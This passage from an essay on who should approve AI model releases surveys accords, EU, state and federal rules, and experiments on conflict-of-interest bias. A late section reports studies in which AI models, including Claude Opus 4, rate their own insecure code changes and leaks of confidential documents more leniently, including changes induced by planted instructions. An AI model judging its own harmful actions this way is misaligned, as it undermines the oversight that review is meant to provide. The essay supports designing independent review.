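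The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults they reveal. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

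None of these four groups has to approve a release. At the invented company, the product lead could approve Friday's update alone without breaking the accord, as long as the controls existed and other people checked them. The board committee comes closest to having power over a release, because it has to make sure known faults get fixed. It could hold back a model until a fault was fixed, or accept a promise to fix it next month.

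In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the accord's first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

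These deadlines are in an awkward order, because auditors may start work a month before the standards they are meant to check companies against exist. They could agree a scope and a fee without knowing what they will have to check. Each company also appears free to write standards that it already meets. An auditor could help by criticising the drafts in January, but would then be auditing rules that it had helped to write.

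The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The public dates are still useful because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor, though it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

### What makes an auditor independent

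The accord calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and could well gain business from stricter rules, but her argument doesn't depend on that. She describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report on controls it helped design. Under the accord, that report would count as much as a thorough one.

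She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review. Reports should also list what the auditor did not examine. That requirement would be useful and take little effort to meet. If the auditor of the invented company had to write "we did not test the email tool" on the first page, a director with no technical training could ask why.

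Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop less careful auditors from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million and takes three months, while a superficial one costs $200,000 and takes three weeks. If both satisfy the pledge, a company in a hurry will prefer the superficial one, and firms that do thorough work will lose customers. Minimum standards would keep the cheapest firms from determining how thorough everyone's audits are.

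Standards for auditors' qualifications would not settle who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and a field experiment in India found that changing how auditors were paid and assigned made their reports more accurate. Giving the board committee the power to hire and dismiss the auditor would help, because the executives whose controls are under review would no longer decide who gets the contract.

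### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those serious enough to harm society at large. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter divides the management of these risks into four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each.

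| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company handles risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and watching how they do | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
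| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The chapter's only real separation rule is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the business activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. This is the static form of separation of duties, because it applies to the job rather than to each release. At the invented company, it would stop the head of product from also serving as chief risk officer.

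The rule separates the person who monitors a risk from the person who owns it, but does not specify who approves a release. Another part of the chapter allows a provider to go ahead with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. The chapter doesn't require the person who decides this to have no stake in the launch. A company could follow the whole scheme and still let the head of product decide, while the chief risk officer only monitored the risk.

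It makes sense for product executives to own the risks, because product teams might otherwise treat every danger as the problem of a separate safety department. But an executive can own a risk, by paying for repairs and answering for accidents, without having the final say on whether to accept it. A sentence separating ownership from that final say would have made this useful division of labour a bar on self-approval as well.

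Regulators presume that a provider who follows the four-part scheme has allocated responsibility properly. Providers may also comply through another arrangement, and smaller companies can use a lighter version of the scheme.

The chapter does more to make the evidence independent. It calls for qualified outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider searches and finds nobody suitable. The provider also sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release. Under the Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is a veto, like that of OpenAI's board, and it comes too late once people have downloaded a model's weights.

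### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the process.

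The law lets each developer decide what those practices are. A developer could write that its chief executive approves every release, or that an independent officer must agree. Once the framework is published, the developer must follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the invented company were large enough and had promised that no product lead would approve a release, Friday's self-approval would be illegal. A breach would be hard to show if the company had promised only "appropriate senior review".

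A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a precise rule than a vague one. This may discourage companies from naming their approvers, though customers and journalists can encourage them to do so by comparing frameworks. California could remove the problem by requiring each framework to identify who requests a release, who tests it and who approves it, even if companies still chose those people. Regulators have some room to shape what the law means in practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

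SB 53 also gives safety staff a way around an approver who ignores them. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. This rule also applies to complaints about a chief executive, which Anthropic's own policy does not cover. An employee still has to take the risk of complaining, and because reports can be shared as rarely as once a quarter, the board may not see one until after the release.

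New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have limited what anyone could approve, without changing who approved it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York's internal governance requirements, which take effect in January 2027, will therefore be much the same as California's and leave the same gap.

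### Who could block a release under the federal bills

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine powerful models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer that takes part can therefore release its model even if the agencies object.

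The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes rules that grow stricter with developer size. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers their deployment decisions, among other things, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The website PolicyRisk puts the threshold for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so only a few companies would qualify.

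These verifiers would continually assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, required "large" developers in general to hire verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). PolicyRisk adds that verifiers would have to show independence from the AI industry to get a licence, which would partly fill the gap that Desai found in the accord.

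A licensed verifier is an evidence provider, so the developer could release the model despite an unfavourable assessment, although it would have a damaging document on file. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight under the bill begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. In the invented company's release file, for example, a verifier who arrives in March can check a limit that the release officer signed on the Tuesday before the tests. If the company had instead written its reasons in February, after the decision, the verifier would learn only how the company chose to explain it.

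In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests that would provide the evidence for blocking a release. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts.

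Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A judge in Washington would have to order the block, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains.

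The Senate draft and Anthropic's differ most in whether a model is available during a dispute. If a dispute took 60 days, the Senate draft would presumably keep the model off the market unless a court suspended the government's decision, while Anthropic's would let users keep it until the government had persuaded the judge. Those 60 days may not matter much for a chatbot that the company can switch off, but they decide the outcome for published weights because the company can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

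The word "imminent" could also exclude the cases that matter most. A 5% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people is a strong reason to hold it back, because the expected harm is enormous, but a judge might reasonably find that such an unlikely harm is not imminent. The test suits emergencies better than release decisions, which are made before anyone knows what users will do.

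Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. That deadline is short, but it doesn't limit how long a model can go unassessed. If evaluators visited every six months, a dangerous model released the day after a visit could be in use for half a year before anyone outside the developer examined it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, but this would remove only the most direct incentive to report favorable ones.

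Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, partly because it would override some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted in law.

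Dario Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also defended the company's wider record, including its support for SB 53. Anthropic has said it will revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A company that drafts the conditions under which the government may refuse its releases is in much the same position as a product lead who edits the list of approvers, which Clark and Wilson's model forbids inside a computer system. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and a bill written without them would probably contain mistakes. The protection in a legislature is that other people vote on the text. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according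 to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Internal auditors and a separate board

Companies could divide the roles without waiting for Congress. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that developers should create a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. The team would look for ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Schuett acknowledged that auditors add friction, that management can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise ineffective practices.

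Internal auditors cannot stop a product lead from approving their own release at the time, but they are good at detecting repeated self-approval. Suppose requesters approved 10 of a company's 40 releases last year. An auditor who examined 10 of the 40 at random would have less than a 4% chance of missing all the self-approvals. To recognize them, the auditor needs only the names on each form and a chart of who reports to whom, not knowledge of machine learning. Judging the quality of the tests takes rarer skills, and a developer might have to borrow engineers from unrelated teams or hire outsiders for that part of the audit.

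In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed a more direct division of roles for internal deployment. One team would evaluate the model and its proposed uses, and a separate board would decide whether to allow them. This proposal is closer than the other measures described here to the three-person arrangement at the invented company.

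Independent approvers are also hardest to find for internal deployment. A product launch benefits the sales team most and the evaluation team little, but a new model that writes excellent code helps almost everyone at the company, including the people who test it and perhaps the board members. All of them may want it deployed quickly. The board therefore needs some members who do not work for the company and will not use the model, and its rules should require deployment to wait for the board's decision.

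### The case for an approver outside the company

Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, argued for mandatory vetting in a 2026 memo. The company as a whole is in effect the requester, so moving the decision from one employee to another changes less than it seems to. A government approver does not depend on the chief executive for a salary and can consider harm to people outside the company.

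Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) supports part of this separation. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies and qualified third parties would also run evaluations, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. A law could require testing without requiring approval, leaving the company to decide what to do about the results. Even so, the requester would no longer control the evidence, and an approver who ignored a government finding would have difficulty justifying that decision.

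The most common objection to outside approvers is that they do not know enough. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem, but the company's own approver also relies on those methods. An outside approver has to recognise when evidence is missing and be able to wait for it, but doesn't have to invent better tests than the developer's. Microsoft suggests that governments build on the industry's standards and expertise while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save years, although officials who learn everything from developers may also pick up their blind spots.

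The objection that review causes delay is stronger for some releases than for others. If a developer releases a major model every 90 days, a 30-day review that starts when the model is finished takes up a third of the time before the next release. The government could shorten the wait by testing earlier versions during development and then checking only what had changed. Reviewing every edit to a system prompt would be impractical, so a law would need a threshold for which changes require review, and companies would then have a reason to describe large changes as small ones. The law would also need an emergency route for urgent fixes.

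The hardest objection to answer is political interference. An official who can hold up a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars can ask for favours in return, such as softer answers to questions about the president or better terms on a military contract. Mowshowitz includes a clash with the Department of War among the costly stands that Amodei says Anthropic has taken. A company in such a dispute would have good reason to fear a government that could also block its next model.

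Governments can also be too lenient. An administration that sees AI as a race against other countries gains from each release by its country's companies, so it is partly a requester too. Its approval might then do harm by reassuring the public and letting the company's chief executive share the blame for an accident.

If the law requires both the company and the government to approve a release, a lenient official cannot force out a model that the company wants to hold back, and the main danger is an official who refuses for bad reasons. Published criteria, written reasons, a fixed term of office and an appeal to a court that could see the test results would make such refusals harder to disguise. The law would also need a deadline for the official's decision, because an official who never replies can block a release without giving a reason. Releasing the model automatically when the deadline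 passes would reward a developer for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, so it would be safer to send the case to the court and hold the model back until a judge has ruled.

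## Experiments: how people and AI models judge work they have a stake in

The case for a separate approver depends partly on the claim that people who want a release judge it less well, even when they try to be fair. Experimenters can test this by randomly giving some people a stake in what they judge. If those people judge differently on average, the stake is the likely cause, because nobody chose it. Researchers have run such tests on students, professional auditors and the auditing of several hundred Indian factories. More recently, they have studied AI models that grade their own work.

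### Asking an advocate to be neutral

A product lead who argues for an update and then approves it has to switch from advocate to judge. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can make that switch. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then each gave the experimenters a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

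The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents' figures averaged $4.2 million below the panel's, but the agents thought that their role had lowered them by only about $130,000.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's result, and some could hope for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a further experiment with 112 new people, every agent received a fixed fee and some never met their client, but the two sides still ended up $5 million apart. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship. But agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they had nothing to gain from it. Cancelling the product lead's launch bonus would therefore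 be a poor substitute for giving the decision to someone else.

The bias also appears quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court case. Each student was randomly assigned to be an advocate for the government, an advocate for the defendant or a judge. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case when they predicted the result. More than half of the government's advocates expected the government to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. Because the two groups had read the same material, at least one of them was wrong on average, though the right forecast is unknown.

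Judgements of fairness shift in the same way. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Both sides read the same documents and predicted what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants', and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of one of these experiments in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results. The product lead with three arguable answers is in much the same position as the plaintiffs, because the facts allow more than one honest reading.

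Professionals can be biased too. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Years of experience made no difference. The result is only just statistically significant, and the cases were hypothetical. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

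Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, a company cannot rely on asking its product lead whether they are biased, since even a sincere "no" is weak evidence.

### Defending an earlier decision

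People also have a stake in choices they have already made. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who allocates research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. They then heard how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.

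Staw called this escalating commitment. The students who gave more had no private information to justify their confidence, because they all worked from the same case. But they had only imaginary money to lose. Real blame could make people defend a failing choice harder or make them more careful.

A product lead who chose the design, defended it in meetings and then requested the release has made three such commitments before anyone decides whether to approve it. But approvers make commitments too. If complaints come in during the invented company's 14-day trial and the product lead asks for an extension, the release officer may feel that refusing would mean admitting the first approval was a mistake. A company with two release officers could let the other one decide on extensions.

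### Reminders, lists and accountability

Telling people to be fair does little if they already think they are. In two semesters, before the students made their predictions, Spamann reminded half of them that they had been acting as advocates and asked for their view as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect.

People's predictions were much less biased when they first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the road-accident case to 98 MBA students and asked half of them to make such a list before predicting the award. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of about $21,800 without the list and about $4,700 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had achieved nothing, because they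 expected their opponents to show it and thought themselves immune.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 49 pairs. Still, listing the best reasons against a release takes almost no effort, and a release form could require the product lead to do it. This would help most with weaknesses the product lead knows about but has discounted. It would not reveal a danger that nobody on the team had thought of, and a requester who will also approve the release can write something trivial.

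Accountability, meaning that people expect to justify their judgement to somebody, improves judgement only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. If people know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views towards it. If they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already said. In an example cited by Moore and colleagues, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

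A release officer should therefore explain decisions to an internal auditor who has expressed no view on the launch, rather than to a chief executive who has announced a launch date. The auditor should review how the officer weighed the evidence, and the officer should know about that review before opening the file.

### Disclosing the conflict

Another remedy is to disclose the conflict without removing it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. A release request might, for example, state at the top that the product lead earns a bonus if the update goes out on Friday.

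Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

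Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect their audience to discount what they say, or they may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies. A product lead who has declared the bonus could likewise feel free to make the strongest possible case and leave the release officer to correct for it.

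Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers argue that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the harmful effects of disclosure outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Product leads rarely lie on purpose, so the less encouraging experiments are probably the better guide to release approval.

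Disclosure still helps a release officer who has independent test results and can refuse the request, because it suggests which claims to check first. It is nearly useless under self-approval, because the person who should discount the advice is the person who gave it.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that a change of structure can succeed comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors already needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution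 regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants for two years and randomly assigned about half to the new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) | 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | Engineers repeat a random 20% without warning |
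| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, an audit often cost less than taking the samples would have, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. The researchers sent engineers to repeat the measurements. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just under the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

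An AI developer can look for the same pattern in its own release files. If the limit is 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 and most past updates scored 4 or 5, somebody may be undercounting. The pattern could also be innocent, because product teams may improve an update only until it passes. Duflo and colleagues rejected a similar explanation for the factories because the engineers' readings did not cluster below the limit. A developer could settle the question the same way, by having outsiders repeat some of the tests.

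Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors in the new system still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

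The plants responded by cutting average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which also faced the harshest penalties. When inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for readings slightly above the limit. More accurate evidence seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

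Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also acknowledge that the benefits might fade over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

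The trial concerned outside auditors, but the same conflict is just as common when companies report on themselves. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister's complaint about environmental impact assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." The equivalent in a release procedure is a requester who is also the evidence provider.

### AI models that grade their own work

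Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers and review code, including work the models produced themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) started much of the research on whether models do this fairly with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested three large language models on summaries and found self-preference, meaning that a model rates its own text above other texts that human readers consider equally good. With simple prompts and no special training, all three models could pick out their own text more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference changed roughly in proportion to that ability.

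*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects to the early tests on the grounds that a model that prefers its own answers may be right. A strong model competing with a much weaker one may deserve to win every time, and a judge that always chose it would then be accurate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) addressed this objection by using tasks with checkable answers. It found that self-preference caused mistakes disproportionately when the model's own answer was wrong. This is a problem for release review, which consists mostly of catching wrong answers.

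*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates bias from quality in another way, by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside models give the same answer. Every model in the main test ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not help, and the bias shrank by about 8% when the names were revealed. The models seem to favour the kind of answer they tend to write, whether or not they know who wrote it.

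*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still favour their own work when they grade against a list of specific criteria. On its scale, 1 means no self-preference, and the score reached 1.88 for programs that a model recognised as its own. One proposed explanation, that models favour any text that is familiar and predictable to them, does not seem to account for all of this, because the score was still 1.48 when only the most predictable programs were compared. For answers to health questions, the score was 1.03, or almost no self-preference.

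Self-preference concerns the content of an answer, but models can also judge identical content differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on computer code and on risky actions such as forwarding confidential email. The models rated their own work either in the conversation where they had produced it or in a new one, where it was presented as material from a user. They usually rated it as safer or more correct in the original conversation.

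Models can judge their own actions much more leniently. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in some code files that led models to write insecure changes. A model was five times as likely to approve such a change when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

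The models also became worse at telling good code from bad. When a model rated code in a new conversation, a working change scored higher than a faulty one in about 99 of 100 random pairs. When it rated code it had just written in the same reply, the figure fell to 89. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias models in either direction, so the effect of wording probably depends on the task. Using a new conversation is a more reliable precaution than changing the wording, and Khullar and colleagues consider most of the failures they found fairly easy to avoid this way.

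In these experiments, the bias was often weak or absent when a model rated code from another model, even if the conversation made that code look like its own. A developer who tests an AI reviewer on a stock set of examples before relying on it could therefore conclude that it is reliable, and then see it fail when it reviews its own work. The experiments used short, simple tasks and models that have since been replaced, so the size of the bias in a long project with a current model is uncertain.

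### Whether a second model is independent

Starting a new conversation removes the cue that the model is reviewing its own work, but the model keeps the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. A second copy of the model that wrote an update is therefore more like a person rereading their own work the next morning than a colleague reviewing it. A model from another developer is a more promising reviewer because it didn't write the update, though it may still make the same mistakes.

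*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so models don't count as alike just because both are usually right. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A developer that picks the best available reviewer for its best model may therefore get one that makes many of the same mistakes.

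*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different developers. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors always rose and fell together. For human forecasters the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some of the models may have seen answers in their training data, but removing the suspect questions left the correlation almost unchanged.

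The three models' average correlation of 0.77 removes most of the benefit of asking more than one of them. The table assumes all forecasters are equally accurate, and applies the same correlations to two reviewers who each pass 20% of bad releases.

| Correlation between errors | Squared error removed by averaging three forecasts | Bad releases that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 67% | 4% |
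| 0.2 (typical of people) | 53% | 7% |
| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 15% | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 0% | 20% |

Forecasting differs from reviewing a release, so 16% is only an illustration, but it shows why using two brands of model is weak evidence of independence. A developer can measure the overlap by planting 100 known faults in a set of updates. If the first reviewer misses 20, an independent second reviewer that misses a fifth of all faults should miss about 4 of those 20. If it misses 15, the two reviewers mostly miss the same faults, and the second review adds little. The updates should include some that the reviewing models wrote, because stock examples can hide self-attribution bias.

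On this evidence, a second model should not count as an independent approver. A model from another developer can provide useful extra evidence, especially if someone other than the requester controls its instructions. Another copy of the model that wrote the change is useful for catching slips. A model approving its own change in the same conversation is equivalent to a person approving their own change.

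### From pollution audits to release decisions

The Gujarat trial is the most persuasive of these experiments because it had random assignment and involved real money and penalties. But it tested the independence of the people who supply evidence. The regulator, who decided how to act on that evidence, was separate from the plants throughout. The trial therefore supports letting a board committee or an outside body choose and pay an AI developer's auditors, but it is weaker evidence about who should approve a release.

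An 80% improvement is also unlikely at AI developers, because Gujarat's auditors were competing to sell reports for less than the cost of honest work, and most AI evaluation teams probably have less room to improve. AI tests are also harder to check than chimney smoke, because graders can honestly disagree. Even so, a company could have outsiders grade a random fifth of the answers without telling the evaluation lead in advance which ones.

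The valuation experiments are closer to self-approval, because the same person first argued for one side and then had to judge impartially. Those agents were strangers with a few dollars at stake, whereas a product lead may have spent a year on the update. Longer involvement does not seem to remove the bias. Spamann cites a study of law students who had typically spent more than 30 hours preparing for a mock trial and still favoured their assigned side. But product leads can learn from earlier releases that went wrong, while the students and agents judged only once.

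A more serious limitation is that the experimenters gave both sides the same information. At a real company, the product lead knows more than the release officer. The experiments show that a stake distorts judgement, but not whether this distortion outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge. The AI code review experiments are closer to actual practice, because companies already ask models to write changes and review them.

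A developer could test this directly on low-risk changes, such as small prompt edits. It could randomly send half of them to a separate approver, let requesters approve the other half, and count how many in each group it later had to undo. If the true undo rates were 4% under self-approval and 2% with a separate approver, the developer would need about 2,300 edits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that makes several edits a day could reach that number in two or three years, and a company with many such teams could do so in a few months.

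## Field data: approval procedures and how releases turn out

Organisations approve changes in different ways, and researchers have compared the results in software, banking and medicine. Their data come from work with real consequences. A developer that instead ran an experiment, randomly assigning releases to separate approvers, might wait years for a clear answer. But organisations choose their own procedures, so a company with strict approval may differ from others in ways that also affect its releases. The surveys of ordinary software teams are evidence against approval by people outside the team.

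### Approval boards and failed changes

Many companies require a change advisory board, or a senior manager outside the team, to approve a change before it goes live. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google acquired, surveys software professionals about these procedures and how their releases turn out. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, published their early findings in the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

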